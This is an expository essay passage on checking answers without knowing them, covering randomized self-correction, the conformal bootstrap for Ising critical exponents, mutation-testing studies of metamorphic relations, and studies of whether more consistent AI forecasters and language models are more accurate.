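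Asking for more than the answer can also make a problem checkable. In the shortest-path example, a tester could confirm that a route existed but not that every other route was at least as long. Suppose the program must also report the distance from the starting point to every other point, with zero for the starting point. The tester checks that no point's reported distance exceeds a neighbour's reported distance plus the length of the link between them. Adding these inequalities along any route shows that the route is at least as long as the distance reported for its end. If the program's own route has exactly that length, it is the shortest. This check uses no randomness and leaves no doubt, and the work it takes grows only with the number of links.

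A problem is checkable in these ways when the overseer can verify, with little computation, evidence that only a correct answer can have, such as factors that multiply to give the original number, or when the answer at one input follows from answers at random inputs. The second property has uses well beyond arithmetic. *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015) describes the linearity test as a first step in checking proofs written in a special code. The test rejects a purported proof if its encoding is far from every linear function, so later steps can assume the encoding is close to linear.

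### Critical exponents from consistency alone

In one case from physics, constraints nearly determine an answer without any system proposing one. The *Ising model* is a grid of tiny magnets that each point up or down and tend to match their neighbours. Above a critical temperature *T*c, the grid has no overall magnetization. Near *T*c, the distance over which magnets influence each other grows in proportion to |*T* − *T*c|^(−ν). At *T*c, the correlation between two magnets a distance *d* apart in a three-dimensional grid falls as 1/*d*^(1+η). The numbers ν and η, called *critical exponents*, also describe water at its critical point. *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* (2026) notes that no exact formulas are known for the correlations among four points in the three-dimensional model.

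The *conformal bootstrap* narrows down the exponents by elimination. Physicists assume that at *T*c the model has *conformal symmetry*, meaning its statistics stay the same under any transformation that preserves angles, even one that magnifies some places more than others. This symmetry fixes every correlation between two or three points, apart from a list of unknown numbers. Two of these, the *scaling dimensions* Δσ and Δε, give the exponents through η = 2Δσ − 1 and ν = 1/(3 − Δε). The same list determines the correlation among four points, which physicists can compute in different ways, for example by combining points 1 and 2 first or points 2 and 3 first. The results must agree wherever the four points are, which gives infinitely many equations.

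Rychkov (2025), in *Conformal bootstrap*, recalls an early argument that shows how such equations exclude theories. For a class of four-dimensional theories, the equations required a sum of curves with non-negative weights to equal a constant. A constant has no curvature, so the curvatures had to cancel at the midpoint. Rychkov and his collaborators noticed that nearly every permitted curve bent upwards there. The only exceptions came from directionless quantities with a scaling dimension below about 3.6, so every theory in the class had to contain at least one. Computers now search for far more elaborate combinations of this kind, and when they find one that can't cancel for a candidate pair (Δσ, Δε), no theory with those values can exist.

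*Solving the 3D Ising Model with the Conformal Bootstrap* (2012) applied the method to a single four-point correlation and obtained a boundary between allowed and excluded values, with a kink close to the Ising model's estimated position. Filip Kos, David Poland and David Simmons-Duffin later added correlations that mix the two quantities behind Δσ and Δε, which shrank the allowed values near the kink to a small closed island. *Bootstrapping the 3d Ising Stress Tensor* (Chang, Dommes and colleagues, 2024) used nine four-point correlations, including some that involve the flow of energy and momentum, and shrank the island's area by a further factor of 40 to 50. It gives Δσ = 0.518148806 and Δε = 1.41262528, with uncertainties in the last two digits of each. *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* still used these values in 2026.

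Simulations start from the magnets and their interactions, which the bootstrap never uses. Hasenbusch (2021), in *Restoring isotropy in a three-dimensional lattice model*, tuned a related grid model to reduce the distortions caused by its finite size and its cubic shape. Kaupužs and Melnik (2022), in *Corrections to scaling in the 3D Ising model*, simulated grids up to 3,456 magnets wide. *Seven- and eight-loop critical exponents of the three-dimensional Ising model* (2026) also lists estimates from a high-temperature series, a formula that starts from very hot magnets and adds corrections term by term.

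| Source of the estimate | η | ν |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap, Chang and colleagues | 0.036297612 ± 0.000000048 | 0.62997097 ± 0.00000012 |
| Simulation, Hasenbusch | 0.036284 ± 0.000040 | 0.62998 ± 0.00005 |
| Simulation, Kaupužs and Melnik | 0.03632 ± 0.00013 | 0.63017 ± 0.00031 |
| High-temperature series | 0.03639 ± 0.00015 | 0.63012 ± 0.00016 |

Every estimate agrees with the bootstrap within its own uncertainty. Methods this different are unlikely to share a mistake, so the agreement is good evidence for the first four or so decimal places. Hasenbusch's estimates can't confirm the remaining digits, because their uncertainty is about 400 times the bootstrap's for ν and 800 times for η.

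Those digits depend on assumptions beyond the symmetry. Chang and colleagues assume that σ and ε, whose scaling dimensions are Δσ and Δε, are the only two directionless quantities with a scaling dimension below 3. Rychkov regards this as more a definition of the Ising theory than an assumption about it. Physically, it means an experimenter has only two things to tune, such as temperature and magnetic field. Chang and colleagues also assume conservative gaps between certain other dimensions. For example, they require one dimension to be at least 4 when its estimated value is about 5.5.

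The calculations can also go wrong. Chang and colleagues recomputed an earlier island and found that it was slightly too small, so its published errors were too. They also report that a few superfluous equations can, through numerical instability, appear to exclude the whole region that contains the Ising model, and an overseer who didn't already know that the model exists might have believed this result.

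Reehorst (2026), in *Region bounds, error margins and certified positivity in the numerical conformal bootstrap*, argues that published bootstrap bounds are not yet theorems, because researchers test isolated points and infer what lies between them, check finitely many of the infinitely many conditions, replace exact functions with approximations, and round their numbers. Reehorst closes all four gaps with exact arithmetic, but the proved range for ν, from 0.5650 to 0.6897, is about 500,000 times as wide as Chang and colleagues' range. The proof assumes that Δσ lies between 0.505 and 0.5405. It also assumes a lower bound of 5.5 on a dimension that Chang and colleagues required only to be at least 4. Chang and colleagues list that dimension as 5.499 ± 0.017, which is compatible with the assumption but does not establish it. Reehorst has proved the analytic groundwork for a version without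 this assumption, but the final computations remain to be done.

Even a perfect calculation would need outside evidence to connect the island to the Ising model. Rychkov describes a "continent" of other allowed values, some of which belong to theories with different symmetries that resemble the Ising model in these correlations. Physicists know to look on the island because experiments and simulations had already given rough values for the exponents. Nobody has proved that the island contains only one theory. The method has also done less well with certain theories of magnetism and electricity in two space dimensions. Researchers have not managed to confine these to small islands, partly because their larger scaling dimensions make the bounds tighten more slowly as the calculation grows.

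### Why most questions lack this structure

In the linearity test and the bootstrap, each unknown value appears in many equations, so a system that gets one value wrong must also get many others wrong in a coordinated way to satisfy them all. Each random trial of Freivalds' test combines a million separate equations, one for each entry of the product. Both tests use randomness so that a system can't confine its errors to places the overseer doesn't check. The bootstrap doesn't need randomness because it imposes the equations directly on every candidate. Anchors are needed only when several candidates satisfy all the equations, so a matrix product needs none and a linear function needs a few.

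Self-correction works because *x* + *r* and *r* each look like any other input, so the system's weakness at *x* doesn't affect its replies. Forecasts lack this structure. The expected evidence rule ties the probability that colds halve by 2040 to conditional forecasts for any other event *B*, and an overseer could pick *B* at random. But every conditional question about colds is still a question about colds, and a system that overestimates progress on vaccines will probably do so in all of them. The original question also can't be written as a sum of two unrelated ones.

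The same is true of most questions about medicine, law, history or policy. No rule lets an overseer work out whether a drug works from the effects of other drugs chosen at random, and no overseer has a short list of values that would determine the rest. Exact checks may still apply to parts of these answers. If a system predicts inflation by multiplying large matrices, an overseer can use Freivalds' test to check the multiplication, but not whether the numbers in the matrices describe the economy.

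## Experiments with planted errors in software

Software testers can measure a constraint's miss rate because they plant the errors themselves. A copy of a working program with one planted error is a *mutant*, and a test that exposes the error *kills* the mutant.

A tool usually makes the mutants through small mechanical edits, such as changing a plus to a minus or "less than" to "less than or equal to". The experimenter runs each mutant on a set of inputs and on the related inputs that a metamorphic relation specifies, then records whether any outputs break the relation. Because the original program supplies the right outputs, the experimenter can also count how many mutants a full oracle would kill. Some edits don't change any output, so no test can kill these *equivalent* mutants, and counting them as errors would make every constraint seem less effective than it is.

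Testers also judge tests by *code coverage*, the share of the program that the tests run. According to *Etna* (2026), which describes a platform for comparing testing tools, higher coverage does not always mean that tests find more bugs. The platform's developers therefore use mutants, picked by hand so that each violates some property that the tests check. This is a fair way to compare methods of generating inputs, but it cannot show how many errors satisfy every property. Measuring that requires mutants made without regard to the constraints.

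*Teralizer* (2025), a paper on generating tests automatically, describes two assumptions behind mutation testing. The *competent programmer hypothesis* is that real faults are small deviations from correct programs. The *coupling effect* is that tests which detect simple faults also detect more complex ones. Both are more plausible for human programmers than for a trained AI system.

### How many relations are enough

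Liu and colleagues applied this design to five Java programs with 4,733 mutants between them. They recruited university students who knew nothing about metamorphic testing and trained them for three hours. Each student then worked alone on a program for up to ninety minutes, listing as many relations as possible. One relation for the matrix program is that doubling every number in one matrix doubles the product. Some students worked on two programs, so the 51 lists came from fewer than 51 students. After the researchers discarded duplicates and 11 invalid relations, 99 remained.

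Liu and colleagues compared the relations with two benchmarks, giving every method about 1,000 runs per mutant. The lower benchmark was random testing without an oracle, which can only notice a crash. The upper one was random testing with the original program as the oracle. They scored a set of relations by how much of the gap it closed:

score = (mutants the relations caught − mutants that crashed) / (mutants the oracle caught − mutants that crashed).

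If 100 mutants crash, the oracle catches 600 and a relation catches 500, with the crashes included in both counts, then the relation scores 400/500, or 0.8, once the crashes are subtracted. It misses roughly 20% of the errors that an oracle could catch and a crash would not reveal.

Used alone, 19 of the 99 relations scored at least 0.9, 55 scored at least 0.5, and 14 scored below 0.1. The last column of the table shows the average number of relations, drawn arbitrarily from the list, needed to reach 0.9.

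| What the program does | Lines of code | Mutants | Relations found | Score of all relations together | Relations needed for 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds a point's nearest neighbours | 153 | 698 | 16 | 0.96 | 5 |
| Simplifies a finite automaton (an abstract machine) | 929 | 1,660 | 16 | 1.03 | 4 |
| Packs items into several knapsacks | 808 | 1,905 | 27 | 1.02 | 4 |
| Multiplies matrices that are mostly zeros | 259 | 212 | 22 | 1.18 | 3 |
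| Covers a set with a few of its subsets | 211 | 258 | 18 | 1.00 | 6 |

Scores above 1 are possible because a relation generates new inputs. Some mutants gave wrong answers on those inputs but not on the random ones, so an oracle that checked only the outputs for the random inputs could not detect them.

A single student's relations scored at least 0.9 in 30 of the 51 cases and at least 0.5 in 48. The pooled relations of every team of four to seven students scored at least 0.95.

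Liu and colleagues offer an analogy for why so few relations suffice. If a program is supposed to compute a polynomial, a competent programmer's mistake will probably produce a similar polynomial. Two different polynomials agree at only a few points, so checking a few values will probably tell them apart. The mutant counts are better evidence than this analogy, because the values in the analogy are correct answers, or anchors, and a relation can be much weaker than an anchor. For example, if the right polynomial satisfies *f*(*x*) = *f*(−*x*), a program that returns twice the right value also satisfies it at every *x*.

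An earlier experiment gave lower figures for individuals. In *An Experimental Study to Compare the Use of Metamorphic Testing*, Zhang, Chan and colleagues had 38 postgraduates write metamorphic relations, which compare answers with one another, and assertions, which inspect answers one at a time, for three open-source Java programs. They then ran both on 576 mutants that were not equivalent to the originals. The average student's relations killed 59 to 63% of the mutants, depending on the program, while their assertions killed only 37 to 40%, even though the students wrote more than twice as many assertions as relations.

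Pooling all 38 students' relations raised the share of mutants caught to 98%, 95% and 83% on the three programs. The 83% was for a program that sorts financial transactions. The average student missed 41% of that program's mutants, so two students whose misses were independent would together miss 0.41², or 17%, the same share that all 38 missed. Some mutants are probably hard for everyone, and students often think of the same relations. For the text-search program, they found only 18 distinct relations, and about six students thought of each one.

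### Which relations catch the most

If overlap wastes effort, an overseer should choose relations that differ. To test this, Liu and colleagues asked four experienced testers to group the 99 relations by similarity. They then compared relations drawn from different groups with the same number drawn at random. Overall, the relations from different groups killed more mutants and gave steadier results. Both improvements were statistically significant in 14 of the 20 combinations of tester and program. The published results include significance tests but not the size of the gain. For two of the five programs, the average number of kills did not rise significantly. The testers also disagreed about what counts as similar. One sorted the 16 relations for the nearest-neighbour program into four groups and another into ten.

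A pilot study that Tsong Yueh Chen and others published in 2004 suggested a less subjective guide, which is to prefer relations that make the program run very differently on the two inputs. Cao, Zhou and Chen (2013), in *On the Correlation between the Effectiveness of Metamorphic Relations and Dissimilarities*, turned this into a measurement. A program has two *branches* at each decision point, one for each way it can go. Let *x*ᵢ be 1 if the first run takes branch *i* at least once and 0 otherwise, and let *x*′ᵢ be the same for the second run. The distance between the runs is

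Σᵢ |*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ|,

the number of branches that exactly one of the runs takes.

They computed this distance for 83 faulty programs, including the Unix tools grep, sed and bash. Within each program, relations with a larger average distance tended to expose the fault in a larger share of tests. The correlation averaged 0.75 across seven groups of programs and ranged from 0.54 to 0.95. Counting differing lines of code instead of differing branches gave much weaker correlations. So did measuring the total code covered by the two runs, except on two groups of small programs. The benefit therefore seems to come from the difference between the runs rather than from running more code.

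These correlations rest on fewer distinct relations than it appears. The 43 relations for one group of programs came from only five rules of arithmetic, two of which the researchers used in 20 versions each. Near-copies of one rule will tend to have similar distances and similar success, so the statistical significance is probably overstated.

When both runs use the same faulty code in the same way, their errors are more likely to agree. For example, doubling the length of every link in a network must double the shortest distance. But a typical shortest-path program makes the same comparisons with the same results on both networks, so it follows the same branches. Chen and colleagues' faulty program from 1998 would pass this check on every network. Computing the return journey, which starts the search from the other end, helped to expose its fault.

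Johannes Mayer and Ralph Guderlei studied programs that compute determinants and, according to Liu and colleagues, found that relations with "rich semantic properties" caught more faults. That phrase is vague, but determinants illustrate one reading of it. Checking that a matrix and its transpose have the same determinant does not expose the faulty formula *ad* + *bc*. Checking that the determinant of a product of two matrices equals the product of their determinants tests more of what a determinant is. It exposes both that formula and a program that doubles every determinant, though not a program that cubes every determinant.

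### Invariants, postconditions, relations and models

Hughes (2020), in *How to Specify It!*, compared whole types of property on the same bugs. The program was a binary search tree, which stores values under keys and keeps the keys sorted so that it can find them quickly. Hughes planted eight bugs in the operations that insert a key, delete a key and merge two trees, and tested each property on random trees. The times in the last column leave out one bug, which corrupted the random test trees, and count only properties that exposed the bug in question.

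| Type of property | Example | Bugs exposed | Average number of random tests to expose a bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant | After an insertion, the keys are still in order | 3 of 8 | not measured |
| Postcondition | After an insertion, a search finds the new key, and the other keys are unchanged | 8 of 8 | 77 |
| Metamorphic | Inserting two different keys in either order stores the same contents | 8 of 8 | 56 |
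| Model-based | The tree's contents match those of a simple sorted list after the same insertion | 8 of 8 | 5.8 |

Invariants missed most of the bugs because a wrong tree can still be in order. Hughes points out that if every operation returned an empty tree, every invariant would hold. The average number of tests a metamorphic property needed to expose a bug ranged from 2.4 to 714, depending on the property and the bug. Many of these properties missed some bugs altogether, but one exposed all eight. It requires that deleting a key from one tree, inserting it into another and merging them gives the same contents as merging the trees and then inserting the key, so an error in any of the three operations can break it.

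Weakening a relation slightly made it miss bugs. The rule that the order of two insertions does not matter is false when both use the same key, because the later value should replace the earlier one. Hughes tried a version that skipped equal keys, which exposed one of the three insertion bugs, and a version that stated what should happen to equal keys, which exposed all three. The two bugs that the first version missed occurred only when the inserted key was already in the tree, the kind of case that version skipped.

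The model-based properties found bugs much faster because they compare the whole result with a trusted one. For the same merging bug, the model-based property needed 8.4 tests on average, while the postcondition, which looks up only one random key in the merged tree, needed 50. If the model-based property fails whenever the merged tree is wrong, the postcondition catches only about one wrong tree in six. An overseer who checks a long answer in only one place would presumably miss many errors too.

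The fastest method needs a model, which is a second, simpler program that produces the right answer, so an overseer who cannot produce the answer cannot use it. Hughes recommends metamorphic properties when a model would be too complex, or would resemble the program so closely that it might contain the same bugs. This approach requires more properties, in this case sixteen metamorphic ones compared with five model-based ones. One person wrote both the bugs and the properties, for a single small program, so the exact ratios are unlikely to hold elsewhere.

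Evidence from ordinary software is broader and less detailed. Ravi and Coblenz (2025), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Property-Based Testing in Python*, planted errors in 40 projects whose developers had already written properties. Each *property-based test*, which checks a property on many generated inputs, found about 50 times as many planted errors as the average *unit test*, which compares the output for one chosen input with a known answer. But projects have far more unit tests, and these found 1,365 of the 1,610 errors that either kind detected. Property-based tests found 467, including 245 that the unit tests missed.

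The most effective tests checked crude properties. Tests that looked for exceptions (errors that interrupt a program), checked that an item was in a collection, or checked the type of an output were over 19 times as effective as the other kinds. Of all detections, 76% came within the first 20 inputs. An overseer of an AI system can expect less from such checks, which work on software because a planted error often makes a program stop or return the wrong type of object. A wrong forecast is still a valid percentage, so these checks would not catch it.

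### When the check depends on the system under test

Properties can also fail to catch errors because of where their expected values come from. Canedo (2026), in *Oracles That Cannot Fail*, ran 12 sets of property tests on an air traffic control simulator with 366 mutants. The properties caught only three mutants that the existing hand-written tests missed, while the hand-written tests caught 64 that the properties missed.

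Some properties took their expected values from the code they were supposed to check. One required a holding pattern, the racetrack-shaped path that a waiting aircraft flies over a fixed point, to be twice as wide as the aircraft's turn radius. The test compared the measured width with an expected width based on the turn radius that the simulator had computed. When a mutation lowered the aircraft's speed from 230 to 200 knots, the pattern's width shrank by 24%, far more than the 6% tolerance. The expected width shrank by the same amount, so the test passed.

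Canedo then replaced the computed radius with values from published flight procedures. The test killed eight more of that module's 46 mutants, with no change to the simulator. In the opposite experiment, Canedo made a sound test depend on the simulator's own values, and it lost four of its 19 kills. Canedo predicted the result of each change in advance, which makes the explanation more convincing. However, all the figures come from one system, and one person wrote both sets of tests.

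An overseer makes this mistake when they ask an AI system to solve a problem and then ask the same system what the answer should be in a limiting case. If a false belief affects both replies, they will agree, so the limiting value is useful only if it comes from another source.

Independent expected values do not help if the tests check the wrong properties. In an earlier fault in the same simulator, an aircraft flew a correctly shaped racetrack pattern 8.5 nautical miles from the point it was meant to circle. The property tests passed throughout because they checked only the order in which the aircraft flew the parts of the pattern, not its position.

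### From planted slips to trained systems

Real faults are a partial check on whether mutants are realistic. Before planting any errors, Liu and colleagues ran the students' relations on the original programs and unexpectedly found three faults in two of them. One was in the matrix multiplication program, where a line set the wrong entry of a list to 1, and 17 of the 22 relations for that program exposed it. The other two were in the knapsack program, where 11 of the 27 relations exposed one fault and 19 exposed the other. Cao and colleagues tested 21 calculators for very large integers that students had submitted as coursework and that had passed. All 21 violated at least one relation, as did eight of ten similar submissions on shortest paths.

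These results support using the relations to find faults, but they do not establish the miss rate. The researchers could not count the real faults that satisfied every relation.

The human testers also had advantages that an overseer often lacks. Liu and colleagues deliberately chose programs on subjects the students already understood, and the students could probably have written the programs themselves. A trainer who knew the programs well checked every relation and usually spotted an invalid one by reading it for less than a minute. Relations are harder to judge without that knowledge. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) had an AI agent infer properties for 100 Python packages from their code and documentation, and only 56% of its bug reports were valid on manual review. A person who did not understand a package would have little way to tell the valid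 reports from the false alarms.

The experiments also measure an easier task than the overseer's. A relation kills a mutant if at least one of about a thousand runs violates it, which shows that the program is faulty somewhere. An overseer of an AI system already knows that the system is sometimes wrong and wants to know whether a particular answer is. Three to six relations that kill 90% of mutants may still miss most individual wrong answers, as the postcondition for merged trees seems to have done.

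A trained system's errors may also differ in kind from planted ones. A mutant is wrong in only one place, so a related input that avoids that place, or reaches it in a different way, will often give an output that disagrees. A language model can apply a false belief to every version of a question, so that its wrong answers agree with each other. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the typical single relation missed 40 to 50% of the mutants, but adding a few more relations removed nearly all of those misses. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova's test on financial questions already combined several kinds of variation and still had a 60% miss rate, which suggests that the model was repeating false beliefs.

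If the mechanism that Cao and colleagues measured also applies to language models, rewording a question is a weak check, because the model probably reaches its answer in much the same way each time. An overseer might do better to ask a question that requires a different calculation, such as working out a company's profit from its tax bill, and compare the result with the profit the system first reported. Mutation experiments cannot settle this, because changing a plus to a minus in a program does not give it a false belief.

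## Whether more consistent models are more accurate

The correct answers to some questions put to AI systems become known later. Anyone who recorded several models' replies beforehand can then check whether the models that broke constraints most often were also the least accurate. If they were, an overseer could use consistency to choose between models on questions that nobody can grade yet.

Paleka and colleagues were the first to make this comparison across many kinds of check. They used 242 questions from Metaculus and the prediction market Manifold, and 1,000 that a language model had written from news articles. All resolved between May and August 2024, after the models' training data ended. The forecasters ran on eight language models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, with and without step-by-step reasoning. Most forecasters answered 500 sets of related questions for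 each check.

Paleka and colleagues scored every violation in two ways. The arbitrage score is the guaranteed profit described earlier. The "frequentist" score is based on a hypothetical forecaster that simulates the future many times and counts how often each event happens. Chance alone would make this forecaster's probabilities slightly inconsistent, so the score measures how many standard deviations a set of replies goes beyond that inconsistency. The table shows how forecasters' average violations correlated with their Brier scores. Lower is better on both, so a positive number means that more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate.

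| Check | Arbitrage: Metaculus and Manifold | Arbitrage: news | Frequentist: Metaculus and Manifold | Frequentist: news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability, two events | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| Conditional probability, three events | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Bounds on "*A* and *B*" | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 | 0.67 | −0.13 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 | 0.61 | 0.24 |
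| Implication | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.30 |
| "*A* or *B*" equals *A* plus "*B* but not *A*" | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| *A* plus *B* equals "and" plus "or" | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Expected evidence | 0.20 | −0.11 | 0.77 | 0.06 |
| Bounds on "*A* or *B*" | 0.14 | −0.24 | 0.24 | −0.31 |
| All ten together | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.85 | 0.66 |

Forecasters that did better on the conditional checks tended to be more accurate, on both sets of questions and by both scores. The same was true of the negation check on the Metaculus and Manifold questions, but on the news questions the forecasters that passed it more often were, if anything, slightly less accurate. The rankings of some other checks depend on the score used. On the Metaculus and Manifold questions, the expected evidence check has a correlation with accuracy of 0.20 by one score and 0.77 by the other, although both scores use the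 same replies.

### Why conditional checks carry more signal

To pass a conditional check, a forecaster needs three or more answers that multiply out correctly. On the news questions, the three checks with the highest arbitrage correlations are the three that the always-50% forecaster fails. A forecaster that moves its answers towards 50% whenever it knows little will have a poor Brier score, and it is most likely to fail those same three checks. That may explain the high correlations better than the number of questions in a check does. The rule that *A* plus *B* equals "and" plus "or" involves four questions, but the always-50% forecaster passes it, and the rule's arbitrage correlations are only 0.20 and 0.02.

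A check also has to be hard enough to show a difference between the models. In 2023, Fluri and colleagues compared GPT-3.5-turbo with GPT-4 on questions that nobody could grade at the time. The table gives the share of cases in which the violation exceeded 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Check | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrase | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Monotonicity over time (such as the 100-metre record) | 42.0% | 16.0% |
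| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

GPT-4 did much better on the simple checks and only a little better on Bayes' rule. If that continues, the simple checks will be the first to stop distinguishing between good models. The rows are not quite comparable, though. The negation score is the gap between the two probabilities, so a strong violation means a gap of more than 20 points. The Bayes score is the square root of the gap between two products, so a gap of more than 0.04 counts as strong. Some of the 58.8% would be minor on the negation scale.

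Simple checks still find inconsistencies. In November 2026, Yuan and colleagues reported a mean squared negation error of 0.047, or a typical gap of about 22 percentage points, for a forecaster built on GPT-5.1 and a news search.

### A small set of forecasters

The sample is only eight language models, some of them used twice. With a dozen independent forecasters, a measured correlation of 0.60 would be compatible with a true value from 0.04 to 0.87, and one of −0.36 with a true value from −0.77 to 0.27. Consistency on negation could therefore have the same weak correlation with accuracy on both sets of questions. The correlation of 0.92 for conditional probability is less uncertain, with a range of 0.73 to 0.98, but it is the highest of 40 correlations, and the highest of many noisy estimates is usually too high.

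Andrews and Sarkar (September 2026) tested 15 models only on questions about next-day stock returns. They asked each model about the 14 events described earlier for 100 combinations of stock and date in late 2025, then ranked the models by arbitrage profit and by Brier score. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.91, where 1 would mean the same order.

The models differed far more in coherence than in accuracy. Average arbitrage profit varied almost 100-fold, from 0.002 per unit staked for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, while Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. The difference in coherence was too large to attribute to chance in 101 of the 105 pairs of models. For accuracy, this was true of 32 pairs. An overseer could therefore rank these models by coherence with much less data than by accuracy, though the ranking would make little practical difference when the best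 and worst Brier scores are 0.02 apart.

The scores are so close because hardly anyone can predict tomorrow's stock returns. Suppose returns land in each of the two outer ranges 16% of the time and in each of the two inner ranges 34% of the time, as they would under a bell curve. A forecaster that always gave those frequencies would be perfectly coherent and have a Brier score of about 0.205, and all 15 models are within about 0.01 of that score. Each prompt listed the stock's previous 60 returns, so a model that estimated the frequencies from the list in the same way for every event would do well on both measures. This explanation for a high correlation between coherence and accuracy may not apply to questions about elections or vaccines, where no such list is available.

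Part of the correlation also follows from arithmetic. With replies of 20% and 70% to the question about colds and its negation, adding five points to each makes them coherent and improves the pair's Brier score by 0.0025, whether or not the event happens. Incoherence always worsens a score that covers all the related events. For Mistral Small 3.2, it worsens the score by at least 0.003, about a seventh of the gap between the best and worst models, and possibly by several times that.

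Another caveat is that several models may have seen some of the outcomes, because their training data extends past the dates in the test. A model that remembered every outcome would be both perfectly accurate and perfectly coherent. GPT-OSS-120B could not have seen the outcomes, because OpenAI released it before the test period.

Andrews and Sarkar also found more incoherence where events are more closely linked. When they asked GPT-OSS-120B about two stocks and then added 16 questions about both at once, the arbitrage profit rose by 0.0024, more than the total profit in the original test. Adding questions can only raise this measure, so they ran a second comparison with eight questions in every set, four about a single stock and four about both. In the "linked" sets, the four joint probabilities had to add up to the probability in one of the single-stock questions. In the "dispersed" sets,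 each joint question belonged to a different single-stock question. The profit was about 0.001 higher for the linked sets, and 0.002 higher in a similar test with two days. A model that seems nearly coherent on simple questions may therefore be less coherent when an overseer asks how events combine.

### General ability as a common cause

Better models may be better at everything, including forecasting and probability. If so, consistency is just another measure of general ability, and an overseer could learn as much from an ordinary exam. Paleka and colleagues made that comparison using MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Their forecasters' error rates on its college-level questions correlated with the Brier score at 0.55 on the Metaculus and Manifold questions and 0.38 on the news questions.

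These figures limit how much ability can explain. If two quantities are related only through a third, the correlation between them equals the product of their correlations with the third. If the exam measured ability perfectly, ability alone could therefore produce a correlation between consistency and the Brier score of at most 0.55 on the first set and 0.38 on the second. The correlations for the conditional check were higher, at 0.92 and 0.71. Those for negation, 0.60 and −0.36, give no good reason to look beyond ability. But an exam is an imperfect measure of ability, and the sample is small, so some of the excess for the conditional check may come from ability that the exam misses.

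Another approach is to change a model's accuracy and see whether its consistency changes too. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on about 52,000 forecasting questions generated from the news. The training rewarded correct answers and well-judged confidence, but not consistency between questions. The resulting model, OpenForecaster, was more accurate. On Paleka and colleagues' questions about events up to 2028, it also had lower arbitrage scores on nine of the ten checks. Violations fell by 75% for the bounds on "*A* and *B*", 67% for the implication rule and 33% for the paraphrase rule.

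Negation violations rose by 46%. The reason is unclear, but on Paleka and colleagues' news questions, better forecasters were also no better at negation. The conditional checks, which had predicted accuracy best across models, changed little, with violations falling by 15% for two events and 3% for three. A check that ranks different models well may therefore be poor at tracking one model's progress. Over all ten checks, the arbitrage score improved by 15% according to the detailed results (the paper's main text gives 44%), and the frequentist score improved by only 4%. These results come from one training run on one small model.

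### Factual questions

Questions with known answers allow a larger test, and the results are less encouraging. Raj, Gupta and colleagues (2023) reworded each question in TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit popular misconceptions, and gave four versions of each to eight models. They concluded in *Semantic Consistency for Assuring Reliability of Large Language Models* that consistency and accuracy were unrelated.

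Their own figures are slightly more favourable. For the OpenAI model text-davinci-003, one measure of consistency had a correlation of 0.11 with one automatic measure of accuracy and 0.44 with another. Those two accuracy measures had a correlation of only 0.41 with each other, so at least one was a poor guide to the truth, which would hide part of any real link. Comparing answers within each model is more informative. For text-davinci-003, 54% of all pairs of answers to reworded questions matched in meaning, compared with 60% among its accurate answers. For Flan-T5 XL, a Google model, the accurate answers were less consistent, with 37% of pairs matching compared with 44% overall.

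Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, used more models and cleaner scoring. They gave 34 models about 53,000 multiple-choice questions, each in its original wording and five paraphrases. The correlation between consistency and accuracy was 0.79 among models with over 15 billion parameters. It was −0.51 among the smaller models, so the more consistent of these tended to be wrong more often.

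Lunardi and colleagues could not fully explain the negative result, but their table of scores suggests a reason. Six of the small models got almost identical scores on each benchmark, averaging 24%, which is what would happen if each of them always picked the same option number. Like the forecaster that always answers 50%, such a model is consistent, since it gives the same answer to all six wordings of every question, but it is right only about a quarter of the time.

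The positive correlation among larger models is partly unavoidable too, because highly accurate models must be fairly consistent. A model that is right on 94% of questions in each of six wordings must be right on all six, and therefore consistent, for at least 64% of the questions. However, a consistent model can still be inaccurate.

### Agreement among repeated samples

An overseer can also ask the same question several times without rewording it. Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, so a model that is guessing may give a different answer each time. *Semantic entropy* measures this. The overseer groups the replies by meaning and computes

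−Σᵢ *s*ᵢ log₂ *s*ᵢ,

where *s*ᵢ is the share of replies in group *i*. Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar had used such groups in 2023 to estimate a model's uncertainty, and Raj and colleagues used the entropy as one of their consistency measures. It agreed well with people's judgments of whether answers were consistent, with a correlation of 0.83.

A model can be consistently wrong. Suppose two models are each asked five times for the capital of Australia. One answers Canberra three times and Sydney twice, which gives an entropy of 0.97 bits. The other answers Sydney every time, which gives the lowest possible entropy, zero, so it looks more certain even though it is always wrong. Low entropy is evidence that a model isn't guessing, but guessing is only one of several sources of error.

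Repeating a question is also a less demanding test than rewording it. When Raj and colleagues asked text-davinci-003 the same question with different amounts of randomness, 82% of pairs of answers matched, compared with 54% when they reworded the question. GPT-OSS-120B gave identical probabilities in all five runs for 95% of Andrews and Sarkar's questions but was still incoherent, so repeating the questions would have detected almost none of its incoherence.

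### Why a confident error survives rewording

A model that has wrongly learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia will give that answer whether someone asks for the capital, the capital city or the seat of government. The better it recognises that these questions mean the same thing, the more consistently it repeats the mistake.

Suppose a model has a false belief and gives the same wrong answer 95% of the time in any wording. It will give that answer to all six wordings 74% of the time. A model that picks at random among four options with equal probability will give the same answer six times about once in a thousand tries. Each additional wording removes more of the guesses but few of the false beliefs, so the wrong answers that pass the check come mostly from false beliefs.

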